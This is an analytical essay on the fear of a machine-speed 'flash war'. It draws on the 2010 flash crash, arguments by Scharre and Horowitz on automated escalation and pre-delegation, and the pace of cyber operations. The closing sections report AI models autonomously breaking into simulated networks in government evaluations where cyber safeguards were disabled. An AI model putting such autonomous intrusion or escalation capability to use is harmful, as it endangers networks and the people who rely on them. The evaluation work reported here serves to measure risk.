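# Machine-speed cyber conflict and the fear of a "flash war"

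## What is a flash war, and why did a stock market crash suggest the idea?

A flash war is a feared but so far hypothetical conflict in which automated systems on two sides react to each other and escalate faster than people can intervene. The name comes from the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and rebounded within half an hour as trading programs dealt with each other faster than people could follow. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team behind the American military's first policy on autonomous weapons, developed the comparison into an argument in his book *Army of None* (2018). He thought the danger was most real in computer networks, where such a conflict is called a flash cyberwar.

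People who discuss flash war often treat three claims as one: that cyber actions are fast, that fast exchanges escalate, and that escalation in cyberspace leads to war. Each claim needs its own evidence. Much of what follows is about speed, less is about escalation, and very little is about war.

### The basic terms

A cyber operation uses computer networks to spy on, disrupt or damage a target. The term covers actions as different as the theft of security-clearance files on 21 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management, which the government acknowledged in 2015, and the sabotage of centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme by the Stuxnet worm, which came to light in 2010.

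Hacking back means answering an intrusion with a counterattack on the intruder's systems, either to identify the intruder or to shut down the computers the attack comes from. Attackers often work through hijacked machines, so a counterattack can easily hit a bystander's computer. In automated hacking back, software decides on the counterattack and launches it without asking a person.

People usually describe human control over a machine in terms of a loop. Scharre gave the standard version in a speech to diplomats, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Washington think tank where he works, published as *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015). With a human in the loop, the machine stops and waits for approval. With a human on the loop, it goes ahead unless the person stops it. With a human out of the loop, the person can neither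 approve the action nor stop it in time. Speed can erode these distinctions, because an operator with a stop button is nominally on the loop but can't use the button in time if the whole exchange takes a few milliseconds. "Machine speed" means a pace like this, too quick for people to follow step by step.

Unintended escalation occurs when a conflict intensifies or spreads without any leader choosing that. Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis feels pressure to strike first. Stability is low when a government expects to lose its forces if it waits, because it then has a reason to strike early.

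### What happened on 6 May 2010

Two weeks after the crash, Schapiro (2010), who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), told the Senate that stocks had already been falling that day amid worries over Greek debt and an uncertain British election. By 2:00 p.m. in New York, before the crash began, the Dow Jones index was down 161 points, about 1.5%.

At 2:32 p.m. the Kansas fund manager Waddell & Reed began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These E-minis were small futures contracts, agreements to buy or sell the S&P 500 share index at a set price on a set date. A single trader had tried to sell that many in one day only twice in the previous year. Selling them all at once would have pushed the price down, so the firm followed the usual practice of having an algorithm sell them in pieces.

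The problem was the algorithm's instructions to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, as WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* summarised the regulators' findings. The sale took 20 minutes, though one of its size would normally take hours.

Volume was a bad guide because high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were buying the contracts and reselling them almost at once. Every resale counted as volume, and more volume made the algorithm sell faster. As a simplified example, suppose other trading stays steady and each contract the algorithm sells changes hands *k* times in the following minute. The algorithm's sales then add 0.09 × *k* times one minute's volume to the next minute's. If *k* is 5, total volume settles at a little under twice its ordinary level. If *k* is above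 about 11, 0.09 × *k* exceeds 1, and both volume and the algorithm's selling climb every minute until the order runs out. Whether the algorithm's rule is harmless therefore depends on how other people's programs behave.

Between 2:41 and 2:44 the price of the futures fell about 3%. Then the fast traders ran short of outside buyers and began passing the same positions among themselves. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 they traded over 27,000 contracts, 49% of the total volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to the joint report of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Meanwhile, traders who profit from price gaps between markets were buying the cheap futures and selling shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

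In the last and steepest drop, the price fell 12.75 points within about half a second on sales of just 1,100 contracts. The gap between the best offers to buy and to sell, normally a quarter of a point, widened to 6.5 points for less than a millisecond. Duffy (2010) gave these figures to the Senate on behalf of CME, the Chicago exchange where E-minis trade. The price movements triggered an automatic safeguard at the exchange, the "stop logic", which paused trading in the contract for five seconds from 2:45:28. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades. The Institute for Financial Markets (2011) found that the pause began exactly as the contract reached its low for the day. When trading resumed, the price rallied by more than 40 points, according to CME Group.

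The Dow had by then fallen nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, CNNMoney (2010) reported. It closed only 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). The pause in Chicago covered only one contract, and more than 20,000 trades in individual shares went through at what regulators called irrational prices, some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled those trades.

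### Who or what started it

According to the regulators' report, the big sell order set off the chain of events. CME Group (2010) objected the same day, saying that the order was genuine hedging and made up 1.3% of the day's 5.7 million E-mini contracts and less than 9% of the volume while it ran. CME also said that the market's mood had turned well before the order. The company had an interest in defending its own market, but its point about size is fair, because an order that small relative to the market could not have done the damage alone.

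The market-data firm Nanex offers a rival account. According to its analysis, the crash began at 2:42:44, when one or more large high-frequency trading firms reached the limit of what they were willing to hold and dumped their positions. If so, high-frequency traders started the crash as well as making it worse. Nanex's account is cited here from NexusFi, a website for traders, and carries less weight than the official inquiry.

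Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader, used an automated program to manipulate E-mini prices on the day of the crash. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to fraud and "spoofing", which means placing large orders to fake demand and cancelling them before they go through. Scharre thinks it is too simple to blame him for the crash. The program was reportedly off during the steepest part of the fall, and Sarao kept spoofing for another five years.

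Which of these explanations is right probably does not matter much for the comparison with war. The regulators and Nanex disagree about what started the fall but agree that fast programs reacting to each other turned it into a collapse. *Army of None* treats the crash as an accident with several causes, each manageable alone, and Scharre notes that on a calmer day the same algorithm might have done no harm. Unlike the other explanations, Sarao's case shows that a person who understands how trading programs react can provoke them on purpose. Scharre raised the military version in 2015, when he warned that an enemy might trick an autonomous weapon with false data.

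### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a rule or device that halts an automated process when it passes a set limit. Stock markets have had them since the crash of October 1987. The market-wide ones now halt trading when the S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day.

After May 2010, the SEC worked with the exchanges to extend the principle to individual stocks. The first version paused trading in any stock whose price moved 10% or more within five minutes, according to Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash*. A finer mechanism, "limit up–limit down", followed in 2012. It sets a band around each stock's average price over the preceding five minutes, and if the price stays outside the band for more than 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes.

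These breakers trip a handful of times on an ordinary day, and they tripped more than 1,200 times on one day in August 2015. So small flash crashes never went away, but the breakers keep them small without anyone having to diagnose the fault first.

### Scharre's argument

Scharre had already used the phrase "flash war" in his 2015 CNAS speech, where he linked the crash to crisis stability. In *Army of None*, he developed the idea into an argument that rests on four premises.

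1. Rivals compete on speed. Reacting first is an advantage, so each side has a reason to be quicker than the other, even at some cost in judgement.
2. That competition pushes people out of the loop, because a person cannot take part in an exchange that lasts milliseconds.
3. Algorithms built by adversaries interact in ways that neither side can predict.
4. War has no referee who can call a halt.

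If all four hold, two automated forces could drive each other into a conflict that neither government chose, before either government could intervene.

Scharre supports his claim about competition on speed with a question that Robert Work, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, asked in May 2016. Work asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" and the machines turned out to decide faster, even if badly. *Autonomous Weapons and the Future of War* (Scharre, 2018) gives the remark in full. The question is good but hypothetical, and Scharre has since supplied some evidence against such a competition. In December 2025 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that a Bloomberg estimate had put artificial intelligence at about 1% of the Pentagon's budget, which he did not think amounted to an arms race. Chinese officers he talks to are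 also wary of the technology and want people to supervise it.

The premise about people losing their place has firmer support. High-frequency trading runs in microseconds, and even a quick blink takes 100,000 of them. Militaries have also given up some human control in one narrow area, defence against rockets and missiles. By Scharre's count in 2015, at least 30 countries had systems that could fire without waiting for approval, because incoming weapons may be too numerous and too fast for a human crew. A person supervises these systems and can physically disable them if they go wrong. It is far less clear whether a person could do anything similar in a computer network.

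The flash crash is most useful as an example of unpredictable interaction between programs. Scharre contrasts it with the collapse of Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty new software placed orders in an endless loop in 2012 and lost $460 million in 45 minutes. Knight had no switch to turn it off. Better testing might have caught the fault in that single system, but the flash crash resulted from many programs interacting, most of them working as their owners intended. The same thing happened on a smaller scale when two booksellers' pricing bots drove the price of a biology textbook to $23 million. Trading firms can at least rehearse with real market data, while a military has no such data on an enemy's algorithms, which the enemy will keep secret. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* makes the same point about autonomous weapons, arguing that nobody can train for,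 test or truly foresee how two opposing swarms would interact.

Heather Roff, a researcher on the ethics of military technology, gave Scharre the example of two autonomous systems patrolling opposite sides of the border between India and Pakistan. Each is allowed to escalate in self-defence and is linked to other systems. Roff worried that these links could turn one robot's mistaken shot into a much wider incident, because one machine's alarm could trigger others to fire before anyone had worked out what happened.

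Scharre wrote in Foreign Policy (2018) that "battlefields lack these fail-safes." An exchange can pause trading for everyone at once, which leaves no trader exposed, but a government that pauses its own systems has no assurance that the enemy will do the same. The exchanges could also cancel the absurd trades afterwards, whereas an attack can't be undone. Work answered that human supervisors would serve as the circuit breaker and shut down a malfunctioning swarm. Scharre replied that the swarm might be out of contact, that the fault itself might keep it from responding to commands, and that a software kill switch can fail like any other software.

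Fast, unsupervised and unpredictable systems need not escalate. The flash crash escalated because the seller's 9% rule increased selling as trading increased. A rule that slowed selling when volume suddenly jumped would have damped the fall. For a flash war to happen, someone would have to give military systems a similar rule, a standing instruction to respond to an attack with a further attack.

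### Physical speed and cyber speed

Scharre's candidate for that instruction is automated hacking back, which he chose after ruling out most other kinds of war. He had raised the comparison with Bradford Tousley, who ran an office at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Tousley called automated trading a "great analogy" for the problems of military automation, but he was not worried about a flash war because physics slows weapons down. A hypersonic missile takes 20 minutes to fly 700 miles, he pointed out, not 20 milliseconds. That is 60,000 times as long, which leaves time for a telephone call. Tousley made an exception for electronic warfare and cyberspace, where a bad event can happen in milliseconds.

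*Army of None* follows him closely. Scharre thought a physical war was unlikely to spiral out of control in seconds, since missiles need time to fly and undersea robots can move only so fast. He did not think this made autonomous weapons safe. An accident that killed many people could make a crisis irreversible, and the victim might not believe or care that it was an accident. But such events would unfold over minutes and hours, so people could see them and try to limit the damage. He considered a flash cyberwar "a real possibility". Automated hacking back could escalate a conflict between nations almost instantly, he wrote, and human oversight of it would be an illusion.

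He acknowledged that automated hacking back was theoretical, with no publicly known case, though he added that the field's secrecy makes it hard to be sure. His closest example was the FBI's operation against Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers. Agents redirected the infected machines to friendly servers, which automatically sent the malicious program a command to stop. People made the decision in that operation and software carried it out, whereas a flash cyberwar would require software on both sides to make the decision.

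Scharre also says little in the book about how a first counterattack would lead to a war. He names a trigger and a speed, but he does not describe a sequence in which each automated reply does more harm than the last. The closest he comes is a hypothetical of Work's in which a machine's counterattack brings down an aeroplane. Only part of a cyber conflict happens in milliseconds. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) separates the tactical level, where cyber moves at network speed, from the operational and strategic levels, where it is slower. Tousley was talking about single events, and whole campaigns may not be able to run at that pace.

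### What Scharre has said since

His next book, *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), describes a broader and more distant version of this worry. In the extract published as *Hyperwar*, Scharre discusses what some Chinese military scholars call a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat moves too fast for the human brain and commanders must hand most decisions to machines. He also discusses "hyperwar", a term that the retired American general John Allen and the entrepreneur Amir Husain use for a similar development. Scharre expects any such shift to happen gradually, over decades.

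This fear differs from the 2018 idea of a flash war, which starts without anyone choosing it. Leaders may well choose to start a hyperwar, and then find that they cannot control the escalation or stop when they want to. The extract is about drone swarms and battlefield command, not cyberspace. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, covers flash wars in the original sense.

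In the December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre put something like hyperwar 30 or 40 years off on land, at sea and in the air. Like Tousley, he made an exception for cyberspace. He said attackers and defenders there would have to cede control to machines much sooner, because cyberspace is software's native environment and the tempo is closer to that of financial trading. He thought a conflict in cyberspace could unfold in minutes, and mentioned Russian attacks that had knocked out Ukrainian digital infrastructure in seconds.

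Asked directly about cyberwarfare, however, he did not mention hacking back. He was most worried about adaptive malware, which could spread, hide and change itself in response to the people hunting it. He had already raised that possibility in *Army of None*, so his emphasis has changed more than his view. Adaptive malware can spread out of control when only one side is automated, whereas a flash cyberwar requires automation on both sides. He also sounded more doubtful that an incident would lead to war. He said that history offers no real examples of accidental wars, and he did not expect a collision between American and Chinese drones to lead to full-scale war unless leaders were looking for an excuse. He was speaking of ships and aircraft, and it is not clear that he would say the same of an attack on a power grid.

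The technical parts of these judgements have dated quickly. Mike Walker, who ran DARPA's 2016 contest for automated hacking systems, told Scharre that predicting when software would write new code towards a goal was like predicting the invention of time travel. In the 2025 interview, Scharre thought current models were still not good enough at software engineering to make adaptive malware work. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* recounts that four months later Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser on its own. That brings the malware he fears much closer. It matters less for automated hacking back, which has always depended on whether a government would give software the authority to strike.

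## When does speed make a crisis harder to control?

Giving software the authority to strike saves time, which leaders in a crisis badly want, but it also takes a decision away from them. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who later directed the Pentagon's policy office for emerging capabilities, studied both effects in "When Speed Kills", a 2019 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*. The article is about lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets on their own, not computer networks, so some parts of its argument apply to cyber conflict better than others.

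### Two variables

Horowitz considers how these weapons may speed up military operations and reduce human control over choices on the battlefield, according to *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a summary of his talk by the research centre GovAI.

Speed and loss of control usually occur together, but a weapon can have one without the other. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) discusses Status-6, a Russian nuclear torpedo that would need more than a day and a half to reach New York from the Denmark Strait. If nobody can recall it, it would keep coming even while the two governments were trying to end the war. A missile defence system is very fast, but it remains at least partly under control if its crew can switch it off.

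"When Speed Kills" applies the two variables to arms races, to crises before any fighting, and to escalation once a war has begun. In an arms race, speed is a reason to field a system before a rival does, while loss of control is a reason to hold back. Each side's decision then depends heavily on what it believes the other is building, and outsiders can see very little of what is being built. Altmann and Sauer (2017) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may look identical, because the difference can be a single software setting. Cyber tools consist entirely of software, so rivals would have even less evidence to judge them by.

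Horowitz also stressed the uncertainty, since nobody knew what military AI would be able to do and its programming was opaque. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) still thought it hard to make even a weak empirical claim about how algorithms will affect nuclear stability.

### The fear of losing quickly

His accounts of crises and of war share a mechanism, which he explains in his 2019 paper with Scharre and the defence analyst Alexander Velez-Green. If one side's forces can act before the other side's leaders understand what is happening, the slower side may fear that it will lose before it notices that it is losing. Even if the faster side has fired nothing, that fear might lead a nuclear-armed government to put its arsenal on higher alert, automate more of the launch process, hand launch authority to commanders in the field, or plan to strike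 first. Each of these leaves fewer steps between a mistake and a launch.

Horowitz told a seminar that fighting at machine speed can bring victory sooner, as well as defeat, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*. Automation can also slow a crisis down. Software that sorts large amounts of data from satellites and drones could let leaders see that no surprise attack is under way, and a rival who knew about the software would have less reason to try one.

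Whether automation leaves more or less time to respond depends partly on what it is used for. Horowitz and colleagues note in a footnote that quick automated reactions may also help when only one side has them but do harm when both do. A government can therefore sensibly decide to speed up and still be worse off once its rival does the same.

The paper covers cyber operations only briefly, but it describes one route to escalation. Autonomous cyber tools might "stumble into" sensitive parts of an enemy's strategic military networks, and the victim could easily mistake such an intrusion for preparation for a nuclear strike. Speed hardly matters here, because the problem is a loss of control over the tool. A tool that took three weeks to wander into the wrong network would cause the same alarm.

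### How many rounds, and under what rule?

Speed is neither necessary nor sufficient for escalation. The two booksellers whose programs pushed a biology textbook past $23 million changed their prices only once a day. The biologist Michael Eisen, quoted in Gizmodo's *How a Book Accidentally Gets Priced at $23 Million*, worked out the pattern in 2011. Each day profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and bordeebook then set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's. Each cycle therefore raised both prices by nearly 27%.

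From a hypothetical starting price of $100, that rule passes $23 million in about 52 cycles. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) reported that the real price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, when profnath noticed. People could have stepped in on any day for weeks, but the price kept rising because nobody was checking it.

The same arithmetic distinguishes the effect of speed from the effect of escalation in a conflict. To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose two automated systems trade attacks, each round takes 10 seconds, and people need 15 minutes to intervene. The systems can complete 90 rounds in that time. If each round multiplies the intensity of the conflict by *m*, the final intensity is *m*⁹⁰ times what it was at the start.

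- With the booksellers' multiplier of 1.268, the intensity grows about two billion times.
- With a multiplier of exactly 1, the exchange continues at the same level.
- With a multiplier of 0.9, it falls to less than a ten-thousandth of its starting level and in practice dies out.

Speed determines how many rounds happen before anyone can intervene. If each round took five minutes instead of 10 seconds, there would be time for only three, and the booksellers' rule would double the intensity. But with a multiplier of 0.9, going faster just ends the exchange sooner.

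The multiplier depends on both sides' rules, so neither side can work it out from its own rule alone. Profnath was undercutting bordeebook by only a fifth of one per cent or less. To stop the spiral on its own, it would have had to set its price below about 79% of bordeebook's, and it could not have known that without knowing bordeebook's rule. Two governments could also escalate without meaning to. If each programmed an exactly equal reply, but its software overestimated the damage it had received by about 13%, their multiplier would be much the same as the booksellers'.

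Real attacks do not scale like prices, because targets run out, an attacker needs a way in before it can strike, and nobody can measure harm to a hospital and harm to a radar station in the same unit. The figure of two billion shows only that nothing in the rule stops the growth.

### Deciding before the crisis

Someone has to write the rule of response in advance. Pre-delegation means giving a subordinate or a machine authority to act when set conditions are met. The case for it is stronger than it may seem, and the best example is a Soviet system called Perimeter. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. In the usual version, leaders would switch it on during a crisis. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and it had lost contact with the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to duty officers in a bunker.

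Former Soviet officers said this pre-delegation was meant to calm their own leaders. With retaliation assured, the leaders could wait out an ambiguous warning instead of firing before they lost their missiles. Pre-delegation of this kind gives leaders time, but only because the trigger is an attack that has already landed. A false detection would still have left the decision to launch to whoever was on duty.

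The case against pre-delegation is that people are bad at predicting what they will want to do. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American U-2 spy planes were photographing Soviet missile sites. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, later recalled that the president's advisers had agreed that if the other side shot one down, "we wouldn't meet, we'd simply attack." They assumed that shooting one down would be a deliberate Soviet decision to escalate. When a U-2 was shot down on 27 October, they changed their minds because it might have been an accident. Scharre tells the story in *Army of None*.

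The written record is less stark than McNamara's memory. According to minutes of 23 October at the JFK Library, the advisers expected to recommend immediate retaliation against the missile site most likely to be responsible, if there was clear evidence of hostile action. McNamara could give the order himself only under certain conditions, one of which was that President Kennedy was unavailable. A second record of the meeting, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council*, plainly leaves the decision to the president and describes eight aircraft ready to destroy the sites within two hours. The JFK Library's minutes also show that on the 27th Kennedy put off until the next day the question of how to return fire.

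The advisers could drop their plan because they had kept the decision to carry it out. Software programmed with the plan of 23 October would have had no instruction to wait. The advisers' assumption was also wrong, since Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had ordered his forces not to fire on American reconnaissance aircraft. Scharre thought Cuban forces had probably fired the missile, but The Cipher Brief, a security news site, attributes the launch to a Russian crew. Kennedy could not have been sure that afternoon what Khrushchev had ordered or who had fired.

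On the same day, authority that the Soviet side really had delegated nearly led to disaster. American ships were dropping signalling charges to force the submarine B-59 to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Its captain had permission to fire if the charges breached the hull. By the crew's account, he ordered the torpedo readied, and Vasili Arkhipov, a superior officer who happened to be aboard, refused to consent.

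David Danks, a philosopher and psychologist then at Carnegie Mellon University, told Scharre that a machine's instructions reflect what leaders wanted when they wrote them. People predict their own preferences fairly well in familiar situations and much worse in new ones. Many situations in cyber defence are familiar, but an attack on a power grid during a crisis between nuclear powers would not be.

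A person at the controls can also recognise a false alarm. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported, with the highest confidence, that five American missiles were incoming. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, thought the odds of a real attack were about even, but he felt that something was wrong and correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned.

Not every operator questions a computer's warning as Petrov did. In 2003, American crews of the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq because they trusted the automation, even though the final decision to fire was theirs. Horowitz and colleagues call this automation bias. As a modest remedy, they suggest that screens report what the sensors measured and leave the interpretation to the operator. Under that approach, Petrov's screen would have reported only the flash that his satellites had measured.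 A cyber defence system could likewise report an unusual login without naming a hostile government.

Altmann and Sauer, who favour a ban on autonomous weapons, imagine two swarms of armed drones facing each other at close range during a crisis. The software has a split second to respond to any sign of attack, and one side's sensors mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame. If the software is set to shoot before its swarm can be destroyed, the false alarm starts a real battle. They add that the danger arises only when both sides have such systems. The drones may be destroyed if they wait, but a defender of computer networks can sometimes unplug a machine instead of striking back, which weakens the parallel with cyberspace.

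### Would governments really automate the response?

Horowitz's 2026 article gives reasons to think these fears are exaggerated. It is about nuclear weapons, where a mistake could kill millions, and its arguments are strongest there. They are harder to apply to cyber defence, because delegating a decision to a machine is less risky and more tempting.

The point Horowitz calls most important is that militaries want their systems to work. They test equipment strictly, and the difficulty of validating AI has been a key obstacle to its adoption by the American armed forces. An early-warning algorithm would be especially hard to trust because there are almost no real nuclear attacks to train it on. Defenders of computer networks, by contrast, face more real intrusions than they can handle, so their software can become very good at spotting and blocking attacks. This supports Horowitz's point as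 far as blocking goes. But a counterattack runs on somebody else's network, in conditions the defender has not seen, so success at blocking is no evidence that it will work. That success may even mislead leaders, as Horowitz and colleagues warn that good performance in peacetime can lull them into trusting a system in a crisis it has never faced.

He also replies that leaders avoid limiting their own options because they want to control escalation themselves. The 2022 US nuclear review promised to keep a human in the loop for decisions to use nuclear weapons. This reassurance applies poorly to cyber conflict. In March 2016 Robert Work, a senior official responsible for the policy on delegation, said the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines. But in a remark that Altmann and Sauer quote, he made an exception for "things that go faster than human reaction time, like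 cyber or electronic warfare". Work did not say which cyber actions he meant, and blocking an intruder is a much smaller thing to delegate than striking back.

Leaders have a better reason to keep control over retaliation in cyberspace, because an automated counterattack would carry the risks of automation and deter little. Giving up the choice to hold back can deter an enemy, but only if the enemy can see that the choice is gone. Horowitz imagined the 1962 blockade of Cuba with robotic ships programmed to fire on any vessel that crossed the line, and asked how Kennedy could have convinced Moscow that the programming was real. Nobody would let an enemy inspect the code. A government with an automated counterattack would have the same difficulty, and showing the code would also teach the enemy how to evade the counterattack or set it off.

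Horowitz also argues that faster detection could give leaders longer to think. If software detects a missile launch sooner, the warning comes earlier while the missile takes just as long to arrive, so leaders have more time to reason carefully. The gain can be larger in a computer network, because software can also isolate an infected machine and stop the damage while people work out what happened, which isn't possible with a missile in flight. But leaders can use the extra time only if the software stops at detection and isolation, and doesn't go on to counterattack automatically.

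Governments that feel less safe may be more tempted to take that last step. Horowitz expects nuclear powers that are confident they could retaliate after a first strike to take the fewest risks with AI, and insecure ones such as North Korea or Pakistan to be more tempted. For computer networks, the nearest equivalent is confidence in recovery. A government that expects to lose its power grid and military communications in the first hour has much more reason to let software respond than one that can restore its systems from backups by the next morning and wait until then to decide on a reply.

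## How much of a cyber operation runs at machine speed, and who authorises the response?

Someone has to prepare a response as well as decide on it. Until AI systems became good at hacking, preparation took up nearly all of a serious cyber operation, and only the final stage ran at machine speed.

### From the first email to the blackout

A cyber operation has roughly four stages. The attackers choose and study a target, gain access to its network, move through the network to the machines they need, and cause the effect they want. The first three stages usually took weeks or months, while the last could take seconds. The early stages were slow because people had to find flaws in systems that others had built, and learn how those systems worked, without anyone noticing.

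In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Lennart Maschmeyer reconstructed the timing of the December 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence, sent infected emails to staff at the power companies on 12 May 2014. It took another five months to reach the systems that control the equipment, and 14 more to learn how to operate them. On 23 December, the hackers entered commands by hand to disconnect about 30 substations, which cut power to 230,000 people. Staff switched to manual control and restored the power within six hours.

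Software can also carry out the last stage alone. Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, had to do so because its target computers had no internet connection through which anyone could steer it. It travelled on USB sticks and searched each computer for one particular arrangement of Siemens industrial controllers. It did nothing unless it found that arrangement. When it did, Scharre explains, it took over the controllers and played recordings of normal operation to the staff. Its designers had limited each copy to infecting three more machines by USB and set the worm to erase itself on 24 June 2012, but it still reached more than 100,000 computers.

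Stuxnet took about five years to develop, so it acted on choices people had made long before. Scharre compares it to a homing munition, which finds its own way to a target a person has picked. Stuxnet had no rule for responding to someone else's attack, which a flash cyberwar would require.

The Conficker worm of 2008 came closer to an exchange of moves. It spread by itself to an estimated 8 to 15 million computers, and every day it generated hundreds of new web addresses, one of which led to updates from its makers. But people wrote those updates, so the contest over the worm moved at human speed even though the infection spread at machine speed. When defenders found a countermeasure, a new version followed, often within weeks.

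### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer thinks that cyber operations are inherently slow. Hackers work in secret through systems that belong to the victim, and the operation fails if the victim notices and shuts them out. He argues that this forces a trade-off between speed (how quickly an operation produces its effect), intensity (how severe the effect is and how many targets it hits) and control (over the system and what happens to it). Increasing one tends to reduce the others. Hurrying leaves less time to study the target, which makes mistakes and discovery more likely. Hitting more machines gives more people a chance to notice.

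He tested the argument on five operations against Ukraine that researchers attribute to Russia.

| Operation | Preparation | Effect | How well the attackers controlled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Computers down for up to 20 hours | Backups restored service before the vote |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people without power | Staff restored power within 6 hours |
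| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months, including work on the 2015 attack | Part of Kyiv without power | Malware partly failed; power back in 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | About 500,000 computers disabled in Ukraine | Spread to 65 countries, including Russia |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 targets hit | Spread stayed limited |

The last two rows, NotPetya and BadRabbit, are the best evidence. For NotPetya, Sandworm hid data-destroying malware in an update to a popular Ukrainian accounting program. The damage cut Ukraine's economic output that year by about 0.5%, but the malware also hit the Russian state oil company Rosneft. BadRabbit used largely the same code, but the group made the encryption reversible and required victims to click on a fake update. The operation took twice as long and achieved far less.

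The 2016 blackout fits the pattern less neatly. Maschmeyer rates it the most severe of the five operations because the malware could in theory have damaged equipment permanently. In practice it did less harm than the 2015 attack, partly because the hackers had formatted the network addresses wrongly. That error may show how hard control is, or it may just have been a blunder. The pattern also rests on only five operations, four of them by one group, which is too few to establish a general rule.

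Healey (2022) thought the argument underrated cyber operations. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that they tend to become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. If he is right, a counterattack improvised in a crisis would probably be weak or badly controlled. Although a weak counterattack would be reassuring, a badly controlled one is close to what people fear from a flash war. The trade-off therefore makes the danger less likely but doesn't remove it.

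A more direct challenge comes from Timothy Neslony, a retiring US Air Force officer with more than 20 years in the cyber field. *Cyber Operations Aren't Slow* (Neslony, 2026) blames delays on the organisation of US Cyber Command, which inherited the patient habits of an intelligence agency. Neslony wants the command to be able to act within 30 minutes. He says that only a few dozen people in a force of about 6,200 can build and adapt their own tools during an operation, and that AI agents could spread those skills to everyone else.

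Neslony's main example is a request to locate a kidnapped aid worker before her captors moved her. Locating someone does no damage to the network, so the example does not show that a fast operation can be both destructive and well controlled. He still expects attacks like Stuxnet and the Ukrainian blackouts to take months or years.

### What AI has changed

Seven automated systems reached the final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge in 2016, where each searched for flaws in the others' software, exploited those it found and patched its own. David Brumley, whose team built the winning system, Mayhem, told Scharre that it was roughly as good as a competent security specialist fresh out of college. The systems competed on a sealed network with an operating system built for the contest, and none could have attacked an ordinary computer without extensive re-engineering.

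The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has a test called The Last Ones, in which a model must attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. No model had finished it before Claude Mythos Preview, made by Anthropic, whose success the institute reported in April 2026. The institute later found that a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and completed Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. These were easy targets. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* noted that they had no active defenders and that models were not penalised for setting off alarms.

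The institute then built Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of about $168, and that its quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Both models did original security research during their runs, which the institute had not seen in its earlier tests.

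The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error initially gave them more access to internal systems than the institute intended, though it did not give them any passwords. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no team watching for intruders and responding to them.

The lack of defenders is the test's most important limitation as evidence about machines fighting machines. The test measured how fast a model can get through a network that does not react. In a flash cyberwar, both sides would react to each other. A defender, human or automated, might notice the intruder in the first hour and disconnect the machines it was using. An attacker who expected this would have to move more carefully, and perhaps more slowly. The 2016 contest was closer to a flash cyberwar in this one respect, because its systems attacked and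 defended at the same time. Nobody can tell from Zero Energy whether the Astra models would have beaten an active defence. The institute regards the result as a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

Real systems are still harder for AI models than simulated ones, but the gap is closing. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation done with OpenAI, found that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

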